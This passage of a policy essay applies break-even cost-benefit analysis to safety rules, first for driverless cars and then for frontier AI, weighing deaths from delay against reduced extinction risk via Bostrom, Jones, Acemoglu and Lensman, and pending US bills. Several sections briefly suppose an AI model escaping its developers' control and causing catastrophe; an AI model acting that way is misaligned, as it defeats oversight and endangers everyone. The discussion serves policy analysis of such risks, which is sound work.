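Those steps take effect on set dates, but a threshold for driverless cars could depend on how much evidence has accumulated. At the rate in Waymo's human benchmark, people would have about 38 injury crashes in 10 million miles. A fleet twice as safe would have about 19, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Showing the same improvement for serious injuries would take about 100 million miles. A regulator could therefore let a small fleet start after track tests and simulations, require fewer injuries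 than with human drivers before it grows, and require fewer serious injuries before lifting the limit on its size. No company would have to prove a reduction in deaths before it had driven enough miles to do so.

American drug regulators have a similar system called accelerated approval. A company can sell a drug for a serious disease on early evidence, such as blood tests, if it agrees to confirm the benefit later. The FDA approved Ocaliva for a rare liver disease this way in 2016. The follow-up trial did not confirm a benefit, and the manufacturer withdrew the drug in September 2025 at the FDA's request. Patients got early access, but the drug stayed on the market for nine years without a confirmed benefit. Conditional approval needs a deadline for the confirming evidence, and the regulator has to enforce it.

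**Limited deployment.** A cap on fleet size limits the harm from an unexpected fault, but it also keeps people in more dangerous cars. The cap is worthwhile only if the regulator learns from the cars already on the road. Until NHTSA amended its reporting order in 2025, companies had to report even a car that scraped its underside while entering a car park. Researchers at IIHS had to remove hundreds of duplicate reports before they could compare Waymo with human drivers. IIHS's president said the reporting system wasn't good enough to monitor a large expansion. Requiring every company to report its mileage would improve the system with little effort, and few passengers would notice.

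**Liability.** Britain holds an authorised company responsible for how its car drives itself, which Chen and colleagues consider a good way to settle who is liable. Liability also gives the company a reason to prevent deaths that no specific rule covers. If companies paid $10 million for each death, the payments would average 2.4 cents a mile for a car 80% safer than the average American driver, or about ten cents on a four-mile ride. They would average 10.8 cents a mile for a car only 10% safer, so liability would put the most pressure on companies with the least safe cars.

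Human drivers would owe 12 cents a mile on the same terms, but their insurance usually pays far less than $10 million for a death. Making only driverless-car companies pay in full would therefore raise the price of the safer option but not of human driving. Juries can also award much more than expected. Insurance Business' *Tesla's 'Mad Max' mode draws scrutiny* quotes a warning about a "nuclear verdict", an enormous award.

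**Disclosure.** In a 2025 survey by the British road-safety charity Brake, 87% of drivers said safety ratings mattered when they chose a car, and 66% said they would pay more for features that protect themselves and their passengers. This supports publishing ratings, but doesn't show that buyers would pay to protect pedestrians. A rating can still reward features that protect pedestrians. IIHS's draft *Intelligent Speed Assistance Test and Rating Protocol* (2026) checks whether speed assistance comes back on each time the driver starts the car. It cites a survey in which over 60% of American drivers said they would accept speed warnings and about half said they would accept a car that slowed itself.

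**Subsidies.** Britain's Electric Car Grant, which began in July 2025, takes up to £3,750 off the price of a new electric car, with larger grants for cars made with less pollution. A government could subsidise driverless cars that meet an ethical standard in the same way. Takaguchi and colleagues estimate that it might take about £4,000 to persuade Japanese buyers, who prefer cars that save pedestrians, to accept ones that save the most lives.

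### A mandate that fails alone

Suppose human drivers would kill 1,000 people a year in the imagined country. Driverless cars are 80% safer and cover half the miles. A proposed rule requires an extra sensor that would prevent a tenth of the deaths driverless cars still cause. Half of the driverless miles are in robotaxis, where the rule would reduce uptake by 1%. The other half are in private cars, where the price of the sensor would reduce uptake by 9%. Overall, uptake would fall by 5%, about twice the break-even loss of 2.4%.

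| Policy | Driverless share of miles | Deaths per year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 50% | 600 | 0 |
| Rule for all cars at once | 47.5% | 611 | +11 |
| Phase one: robotaxis only | 49.75% | 597 | −3 |
| Phase two: all cars, once cheaper sensors cut the loss to 1% | 49.5% | 594 | −6 |
| Rule for all cars at once, with a subsidy that restores uptake | 50% | 590 | −10 |
| The same increase in uptake from a subsidy, without the rule | 52.5% | 580 | −20 |

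Phasing in the rule changes its effect from causing 11 more deaths a year to preventing three a year at first and six later. It works in this case because the rule first applies where it deters few people, and reaches private buyers only when the sensor is cheaper. Delaying the rule for private buyers won't help if sensors become cheaper only when every carmaker has to buy them.

The subsidy also makes the rule pass, but the last row shows that the same increase in uptake would save twice as many lives without the rule. An analyst who compares the combined policy only with doing nothing will credit the rule with lives that the subsidy saves. The combination makes sense if the public will pay for driverless cars only with the sensor, or if the rule protects people whom the cars would otherwise put at unfair risk.

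Subsidies are also expensive, because most of the money goes to people who would have bought the car anyway (19 out of 20 buyers in this example). If it takes £1,000 per car to restore uptake, each additional buyer costs £20,000. Assuming each car is driven 120,000 miles over its lifetime, at American death rates, the subsidy would cost about £17 million per life saved. That is several times the value British transport officials usually place on saving a life, though it doesn't count the injuries prevented.

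### When to loosen or tighten the rule

Phased rules work best when regulators can correct them easily. A software update can apply a new standard to driverless cars already on the road, so a regulator can start with a lenient rule on speed or following distance and tighten it later without waiting for people to replace their cars. This is harder when a rule requires new sensors.

The rule also has to be clear. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025) examines UN, EU, British and German documents and warns that flawed definitions of safety can hinder the introduction of automated cars. A company cannot plan for a threshold if it doesn't know which crashes count or whose driving it has to beat. The regulator needs reliable crash and mileage data and the power to restrict one company without stopping the others.

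A regulator should consider loosening a rule in any of these situations:

- Uptake falls further than the break-even allows, compared with a similar place that has no such rule, and passengers switch to human-driven cars.
- Many users disable the required feature because it is often wrong. Repairing the feature may be better than dropping the rule.
- Companies with good safety records leave because of the cost of complying.
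- Crash reports show that the cars would behave the same way without the rule.

The regulator should consider tightening the rule if cars keep causing the same kind of harm, if passengers become safer while people outside the car do not, or if users change a default mainly to put others at risk. It should also consider this if the cost of complying falls, since fewer people would then give up the cars. In the sensor example, the regulator could extend the rule to private cars once a trial showed that doing so would reduce their uptake by less than 2.4%.

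The regulator should publish these conditions before the rule takes effect. That would give angry owners something short of repeal to ask for, and might avoid a backlash like the one against the seat belt interlock.

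## Applying the method to frontier AI

Some opponents of AI regulation argue that AI will save lives, so slowing it down will lead to more deaths. Critics of an ethics rule for driverless cars make the same argument. The stakes are much larger with AI, which might help cure diseases that kill tens of millions of people a year but might also cause a disaster far worse than any car crash. An analyst can follow the same steps as for driverless cars, but has to guess many of the numbers that are available for robotaxis in Waymo's crash records.

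### The claim

The investor Marc Andreessen made the claim most bluntly in an October 2023 manifesto, writing "We believe any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and calling the deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". In response, Fortune (2023) asked whether anyone was seriously trying to slow AI in science and medicine, and asked about the lives that AI might end. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) said the medical argument could have been powerful, but that Andreessen spoiled it by listing "tech ethics" and "risk management" among enemy ideas.

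Calling these deaths murder assumes that the delay is unjustified, because it leaves out anyone the delay might save. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has tried to count both groups, and his conclusions differ greatly depending on whose lives he includes. *Astronomical Waste* (2003) considers everyone who might ever live if humanity spread through space. Delay would prevent an enormous number of those lives, but extinction would prevent all of them, so by this reckoning cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years.

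In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers only people who are already alive. He expects that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, could cure most diseases and reverse ageing. Without it, 170,000 people die every day. Some warn that everyone will die if anyone builds such a system, and Bostrom answers that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". He compares the situation to that of a heart patient who is considering a dangerous operation and will die without it. He adds that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

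### What one medical tool has achieved

Before estimating the harm from a delay, the analyst needs evidence that AI saves lives. Some of the best evidence comes from Penda Health, a chain of clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training followed by a one-year internship. As an officer types up a visit, a tool called AI Consult sends the notes to GPT-4o, a language model made by OpenAI, and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The officer must read a red warning but may ignore it.

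*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared 39,849 visits after Penda gave the tool to a random half of its officers. Doctors who did not know which officers had the tool reviewed a sample of 5,666 visits. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors where officers had it, or about one treatment error avoided in every 14 visits. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they did not feel better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

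A later trial at the same clinics, reported by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tracked outcomes for 9,691 patients over 14 days. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose officers had the tool and 2.0% of the rest. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment probably changes the direction because the two groups were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic had 1,088 patients in the group with the tool and 401 in the group without it, while another had 90 and 585.

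The tool's effect on treatment failures could be anything from a slight increase to a reduction of nearly half. Nobody can estimate its effect on deaths, because only six patients died. At that death rate, a trial would need more than a million patients to have a good chance of detecting a one-fifth fall in deaths.

Single cases can be more striking than the averages. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer who says the tool alerted her to a baby's heart defect she would otherwise have missed. But experts who reviewed 1,000 red warnings judged 42 at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. An analyst would have to subtract any harm done by bad advice from the tool's benefits. Reviewers did not blame the tool for any of the trial's deaths or hospital admissions.

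### From one tool to the next model

These results support letting clinics use a tool like AI Consult, which costs about four US cents a patient. They do not show that frontier AI is safer on balance than what it replaces. A new AI model may have abilities its predecessor lacked, some of them dangerous, whereas a new version of a car's software still only drives a car. AI Consult also used GPT-4o, an old model, and a trained person at Penda decided whether to follow its advice.

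The same model may advise a nurse and help a criminal write malicious software. To judge whether the model is safer on balance, an analyst would have to count the harm to the criminal's victims, but nobody has a total for either the good uses or the bad ones.

The Kenyan studies are more useful for judging how much harm a delay would do. Korom and colleagues think the main obstacle in health care is now putting the models to work, rather than their quality. Officers used an earlier version of the tool in only about 60% of visits. In the first month of the new version, officers who could see the red warnings left almost as many problems uncorrected as those who could not, and they improved only after Penda began coaching them. Penda chose GPT-4o partly for its speed, since late advice was useless. If a rule had delayed the next frontier model by a year, Penda could have kept the old one and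 used the year for coaching, and its patients would have lost little.

That won't hold for every benefit. Discovering a new class of drug may well require a more capable model, in which case a year's delay to the model could delay the drug by a year. But Bostrom points out that new treatments must pass long clinical trials and then reach patients around the world, so AI is unlikely to reduce death rates quickly. The analyst should ask what is holding up each benefit. If it is a shortage of trial patients or nurses, a year's delay in AI may delay the benefit by much less than a year.

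### How much safety a delay has to buy

Suppose a rule delays AI's benefits by *T* years. Once those benefits have spread fully, AI prevents a fraction *f* of the *D* deaths that would otherwise happen each year. As with driverless cars, the delay eventually costs *T* years of the full benefit, however slowly it spreads:

lives lost to the delay = T × f × D

The delay may also give people time to make AI safer. If it lowers the chance of human extinction by an amount *x*, and *N* people are alive, then on average:

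lives saved by the delay = x × N

The delay breaks even when the two are equal:

x = T × f × D / N

About 60 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year. If AI would eventually prevent a tenth of these deaths, a one-year delay would result in six million more deaths. The delay would save as many lives in expectation if it lowered the chance of extinction by 0.07 percentage points, or about one chance in 1,400.

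| Delay | AI prevents 1% of deaths | AI prevents 10% | AI prevents all deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | 0.0008 points | 0.008 points | 0.08 points |
| One year | 0.007 points | 0.07 points | 0.7 points |
| Five years | 0.04 points | 0.4 points | 3.7 points |

Andreessen could therefore be right that a delay will lead to deaths, even millions of them, and the delay could still save more lives than it loses. Whether a year's delay can reduce the risk of extinction by the required 0.07 percentage points depends heavily on how large that risk is without the delay. If the risk is 5%, the delay has to remove only about a seventieth of it. If the risk is 0.1%, the delay has to remove about 70% of it. Below 0.07%, a year's delay could not save enough lives to make up for those lost, even if it made AI perfectly safe. Two people who agree about AI's medical promise can therefore disagree about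 the delay because one thinks the risk is 5% and the other thinks it is 0.01%.

### What changes the break-even

The formula counts deaths rather than years of life lost, but medicine mostly helps old people, while extinction would kill people of all ages. If a death that AI prevents adds ten years of life on average, and extinction would take 40 from the average person, the break-even falls from 0.07 points to about 0.02. If AI ended ageing, people saved by an earlier launch and people saved from extinction would both gain centuries, so the break-even would return to roughly 0.07.

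**Future generations.** Extinction would also prevent all later births. At about 130 million births a year, another 100 billion people would be born within eight centuries. If they count as much as people alive now, the break-even for the one-year delay falls to about 0.006 points. With the vast future populations described in *Astronomical Waste*, it falls almost to zero, so nearly any delay that makes extinction less likely is worthwhile.

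**Lesser catastrophes.** Most disasters would leave survivors. If AI helped somebody cause a pandemic that killed 1% of humanity, 82 million people would die. If the delay itself caused six million deaths, it would have to lower the probability of that pandemic by about seven percentage points to offset them through this disaster alone. The analyst should multiply the fall in the probability of each kind of disaster by the share of people it would kill, and add up the results.

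**Some delays add no safety.** If companies spend the year waiting for paperwork to be approved, *x* is zero and the delay still does all its harm. *x* can even be negative, and Bostrom lists ways this could happen. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during a pause, so that AI advances more suddenly when it ends. An early pause that seems pointless could make people unwilling to pause later, when it would help. Governments might exempt military work, which would then grow at the expense of civilian research. AI might also have reduced some other danger, such as a natural pandemic, so the analyst should subtract the extra exposure to it during the delay.

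### How long to wait

The break-even shows whether a given delay is worthwhile, but a government may also want to know how long the best delay is. Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If ageing stopped and everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Launching would then raise the average as long as the chance of killing everyone was below 97%, because a 3% chance of 1,400 years averages slightly more than 40 years. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

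The 97% figure comes from comparing an immediate launch with a permanent ban, so it gives no reason to prefer launching this year to launching in three years. It also depends only on the average years of life people gain or lose. The same arithmetic would justify a treatment certain to kill 97 people in 100 and let the other three live for 1,400 years, which hardly anyone would accept. Bostrom allows for this in later versions of the model by making each extra year of life worth a little less than the one before.

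To find the best waiting time, Bostrom assumes that safety research reduces the danger by a fixed percentage each year. The wait that gives people the most years on average is:

t = (1/r) × ln[p(h₀ + r)/(h₀ − h₁)]

Here *p* is the chance of catastrophe if the launch happened today, and *r* is the rate at which the danger shrinks. The yearly chance of dying is *h*₀ before the launch (one in 40) and *h*₁ after it (one in 1,400). If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, it is best to launch at once. The formula gives these waits:

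| Chance of catastrophe today | Danger falls 10% a year | Falls 50% a year | Falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | none |
| 5% | none | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |

These waits are too short because the model overestimates how many people die in the meantime. In the model, a remaining life expectancy of 40 years means that one person in 40 dies each year, or 205 million people. The actual number is 62 million a year, or 170,000 a day, because most deaths come late in life. With the actual death rate, the best wait for a 5% danger that halves every year rises from seven months to more than two years. The correction is smaller for waits of a decade or more, because the people alive now will be older and more of them will die each year.

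The timing of a delay matters as well as its length. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after a very capable system exists, when researchers can study the system itself, and slower before and long afterwards. He therefore advises developing the system quickly and then pausing, usually for months or a few years, before releasing it widely. Tests during the pause would help, because the developer could release a system that kept passing and hold back one that kept failing. This is close to the phased threshold for driverless cars, but it assumes that the developer can control the system while testing it and that whoever is in charge will stop if the results are bad.

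Bostrom's critics mostly object to his choice of whom and what to count. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit objected that, besides long and pleasant lives, people alive today want their children to do well and the world not to end. Bostrom had considered love for one's children, and notes that people love their parents too, which favours going faster. Another commenter argued that some outcomes would be worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controlled the AI. Others asked whether ordinary medical research might extend life by itself, and Bostrom agreed that progress there would be a reason to wait longer. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, finds it "abhorrent" to argue for faster AI in present circumstances.

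The objection about extinction is the strongest of these. In a model that counts only existing people's years of life, human extinction is no worse than the same number of ordinary deaths. Bostrom reasonably defends the exercise as one part of a fuller moral view, but then nobody should set policy by taking a waiting time straight from the table.

### Three economic models

Economists have studied the same choice with more attention to wealth. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) imagines AI that makes the economy grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction for each year of use. People should stop using it when another year of growth is no longer worth the risk.

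To find that point, Jones compares the value of a year of life with what a person consumes in a year. The two are about $250,000 and $40,000 in the United States, a ratio of about six. Continuing is worthwhile until the ratio reaches ten, which is the growth rate divided by the yearly risk. The ratio rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and less use for extra money. How fast it rises depends on γ (gamma), which measures how quickly extra income loses its value. When γ is 1, every doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being. When it is 2 or more, well-being has an upper limit.

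| γ | Years of using the AI | Consumption grows to | Chance of extinction accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

If the risk is 2% a year instead of 1%, the target ratio is five. Americans are already past it, so the best choice is to stop immediately, whatever the value of γ. Jones acknowledges that both risk figures are made up. The exercise is useful because it shows that small changes in the inputs can change the answer substantially, and that wealth alone seldom justifies a large risk for anyone who values each extra dollar less as they get richer.

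Extra years of life lose their value more slowly than extra income does, so Jones finds that large risks can become acceptable if AI greatly reduces death rates. The argument for fast development is therefore stronger when it is based on cures than on economic growth. But in the simple version of Jones's model, stopping is perfectly safe and waiting never makes AI safer, so that version cannot show how long a pause should last.

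In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) study how quickly an economy should adopt AI when nobody knows whether it will be harmful. Each industry can keep its old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. If a disaster comes, the industries that have switched suffer damage, which is worse the more capable the technology is, and some of them cannot switch back.

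Waiting helps in this model because each year without a disaster makes it less likely that the technology is dangerous. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the technology is dangerous and, if it is, a 10% chance each year that the disaster happens. After ten years without a disaster, the chance that it is dangerous has fallen to about 8%, and after 20 years to about 3%. It is therefore best to adopt the technology first in the industries where a disaster would do the least damage, and add the others as confidence in its safety grows. Left alone, companies adopt too quickly because other people bear part of the damage. A tax set separately for each industry would correct this. If that is impractical, the government can help by keeping AI out of the riskiest industries until the danger looks small enough.

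The model's oddest result is that faster-improving technology can call for slower adoption. Faster improvement makes a disaster worse, and it makes the distant future so rich that a short delay matters little by comparison. That reasoning suits an economy that will last forever, but the model measures output rather than the lives of particular people, so it leaves out the harm to a cancer patient who cannot wait five years.

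Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that society learns about the danger at the same rate no matter how many industries use the technology. RAND's researchers assumed nearly the opposite for driverless cars, which they expected to improve with use. For AI, both may be partly true. Developers can find some faults in a laboratory, but they may not learn how criminals or lonely teenagers use a chatbot until they release it. The more they learn from use, the stronger the case for a small, closely watched release over a complete ban.

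*Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), by Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell, makes the strongest case for speed. They argue that standing still is not safe because the world is already dangerous. Suppose a certain level of technology brings a 0.2% chance of extinction a year, and humanity needs 50 years to get past it. The total risk is about 9.5%. If progress is twice as fast, the dangerous period lasts 25 years and the total risk falls to about 4.9%. Growth also makes people richer, and richer societies are willing to give up more consumption for safety.

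This argument holds if the danger comes from remaining at a given level of technology, as it might with nuclear weapons, but not if it comes from the step to the next level. A new AI system that has a 5% chance of escaping control has the same 5% chance whether it arrives in 2027 or 2030, unless somebody uses the extra years to make it safer, which is the aim of a delay for safety research. To apply the Aschenbrenner and Trammell result to an AI rule, an analyst therefore has to show that the rule slows safety work as much as it slows everything else.

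### Where users and developers go instead

A rule on frontier AI can cause two kinds of substitution. Users may switch to another model, and developers may move their work to rivals the rule does not cover, or lose their lead to them. Bostrom mentions less scrupulous companies and less cooperative countries as such rivals. Some users can also download a model and run it on their own machines, where no regulator can withdraw it.

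A formula like the one for cars gives the largest shift that a rule can tolerate. Suppose the rule cuts the risk from the developers it covers by a fraction *m*, and that the others are *k* times as dangerous as the covered ones were before the rule. The rule still reduces total risk if the share of the work that moves is below:

m / (m + k − 1)

If the rule cuts risk by 20% and the other developers are twice as dangerous as the regulated ones were before it, the rule breaks even when 17% of the work moves to them. If they are three times as dangerous, it breaks even at 9%. If they are no more dangerous, the rule reduces total risk as long as any work stays with the regulated developers.

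The formula assumes that each developer's share of the risk matches its share of the work. For the worst dangers, the risk may depend more on who first builds a system that can cause a catastrophe. A rule that slows a careful leader by three months does little harm if the nearest rival is a year behind, but it could be disastrous if the rival is two months behind and careless.

Events in 2026 give some idea of the likely scale. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force the AI company Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). Other companies' models and Anthropic's older ones remained available, so most users could switch to a model that was only slightly worse. The withdrawal would have caused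 about 310,000 deaths if it had stopped all the benefits of AI for those 19 days and AI had already been preventing a tenth of all deaths, but neither condition was anywhere near true.

The withdrawal resembles Waymo's pause on the freeways, and an analyst could learn from it in the same way. Usage records from before, during and after the 19 days would show how many queries went to rival models, how many went to older ones and how many people stopped asking. It would be especially useful to know whether hospitals and laboratories had trouble switching, because most of the lives counted in the argument depend on their work. The analyst should also measure the effect on risk, since anyone who switched to a model with weaker safeguards may have added to the danger that the government was trying to reduce.

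Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that the company would delay the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic is still running smaller experiments, and its rivals have not stopped.

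Suppose AI eventually prevents a tenth of deaths. If Anthropic's six-week delay sets back the benefits of AI by two or three days, the same as the dangers, between 33,000 and 49,000 more people die. The delay would prevent as many expected deaths as it causes if it lowered the chance of extinction by about one in 200,000. It also gives Anthropic's staff six weeks to work on security. A critic who assumed that cures would arrive a full six weeks later would put the toll at 690,000. Supporters should be equally careful, because a delay of two or three days gives the rest of the world little time to prepare.

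### The bills before Congress

In *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), Transformer compares three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in ways that matter to the calculation:

- The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards. It would cause little delay unless the regulator blocked a model.
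- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a company released an advanced model. This is a performance threshold.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against other people. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

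If approval took 30 days and delayed every benefit by that long, it would break even if it lowered the chance of extinction by 0.006 percentage points, again assuming that AI eventually prevents a tenth of deaths. But while a rule on release can keep criminals from getting a dangerous model, it does much less about a model that escapes control inside the company that built it. The risky system keeps running there while the public waits 30 days for the benefits. Evaluators inside the company, or limits on training, address this danger earlier.

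Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not start for 18 months, so the analyst should give the bill no credit for reducing a danger that arrives sooner. All three bills also leave the regulation of developers abroad to their own governments. Other countries might copy an American rule, or their companies might gain customers because of it, and whether *x* is positive or negative could depend on which happens.

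Any of these bills could also raise uptake by preventing an accident that would turn the public against AI in general, including medical AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 survey in which 48% of Californians were worried or pessimistic about generative AI and 38% were optimistic or excited. The survey did not test whether a law would reassure them.

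### Where the comparison with cars breaks down

Car crashes are mostly independent events. If one Waymo hits a wall in Phoenix, the others are no more likely to crash that day, so the death rate per mile becomes steadier as the miles add up. Copies of an AI model all share the same faults, and one mistake or one malicious user could set off a disaster that affects everybody. A hacker could also make many driverless cars crash at once, but the number of people a fleet can kill is limited.

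Averages are a poor guide to this kind of harm. A technology with a one in 8.2 million chance each year of killing everyone would cause 1,000 deaths a year on average, about as many as human drivers cause in the imagined country. Yet its record would almost certainly show no deaths. A good record also cannot rule out a very large risk. If the chance of catastrophe were 26% a year, there would still be about a one in 20 chance of ten years without one.

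Regulators can also tighten a rule on cars that turns out to be too lax, but nobody can reverse extinction, which is a good reason to accept a delay whose benefits are uncertain. Bostrom fairly replies that deaths during a delay are permanent too, and that a temporary pause may become a permanent ban. Still, a government can end a pause that proves too long, and the survivors will get their cures late, so a mistaken delay is irreversible only for the people who die during it.

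The people at risk from a robotaxi are passengers who choose to ride and pedestrians in the same city, whereas everyone in the world would bear the risk of an AI catastrophe, including people who have never used AI and would be the last to receive its cures. Bostrom's heart patient agrees to the operation, but a few companies and governments decide about AI for eight billion people with different interests. Bostrom observes that people who are old, sick or poor have the most to gain from an early launch, while the young and healthy lose less by waiting. That is a strong reason to give weight to people who are dying now, but it does not entitle anyone to accept a risk of death for a child whose parents would refuse it.

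The last difference is that frontier AI has no measured failure rate. AI companies count their users' queries, as Waymo counts its miles, but there is no agreed list of harms to count per query. Bommasani and colleagues call the science of AI evaluation immature and note that experts disagree about how likely the worst harms are. They recommend a system for reporting harmful events after a model's release, much like those for drugs and aircraft.

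With such a system, an analyst could estimate a safety gain for particular uses, such as medical advice, and compare models with and without a required safeguard. The analyst could then calculate a rule gain, an uptake loss and a break-even from real counts, as with driverless cars. The reports would help less with extinction, because nobody would survive to report it. For that risk, the analyst has to rely on tests, near misses and expert judgement, and should publish the break-even beside a wide range of estimates. An entry for a one-year delay might read, "The delay would lead to about six million deaths if AI would eventually prevent a tenth of all deaths. It is justified if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 0.07 percentage points. Our experts' estimates range from zero to one percentage point, and the experts disagree mainly about whether the work would move abroad."
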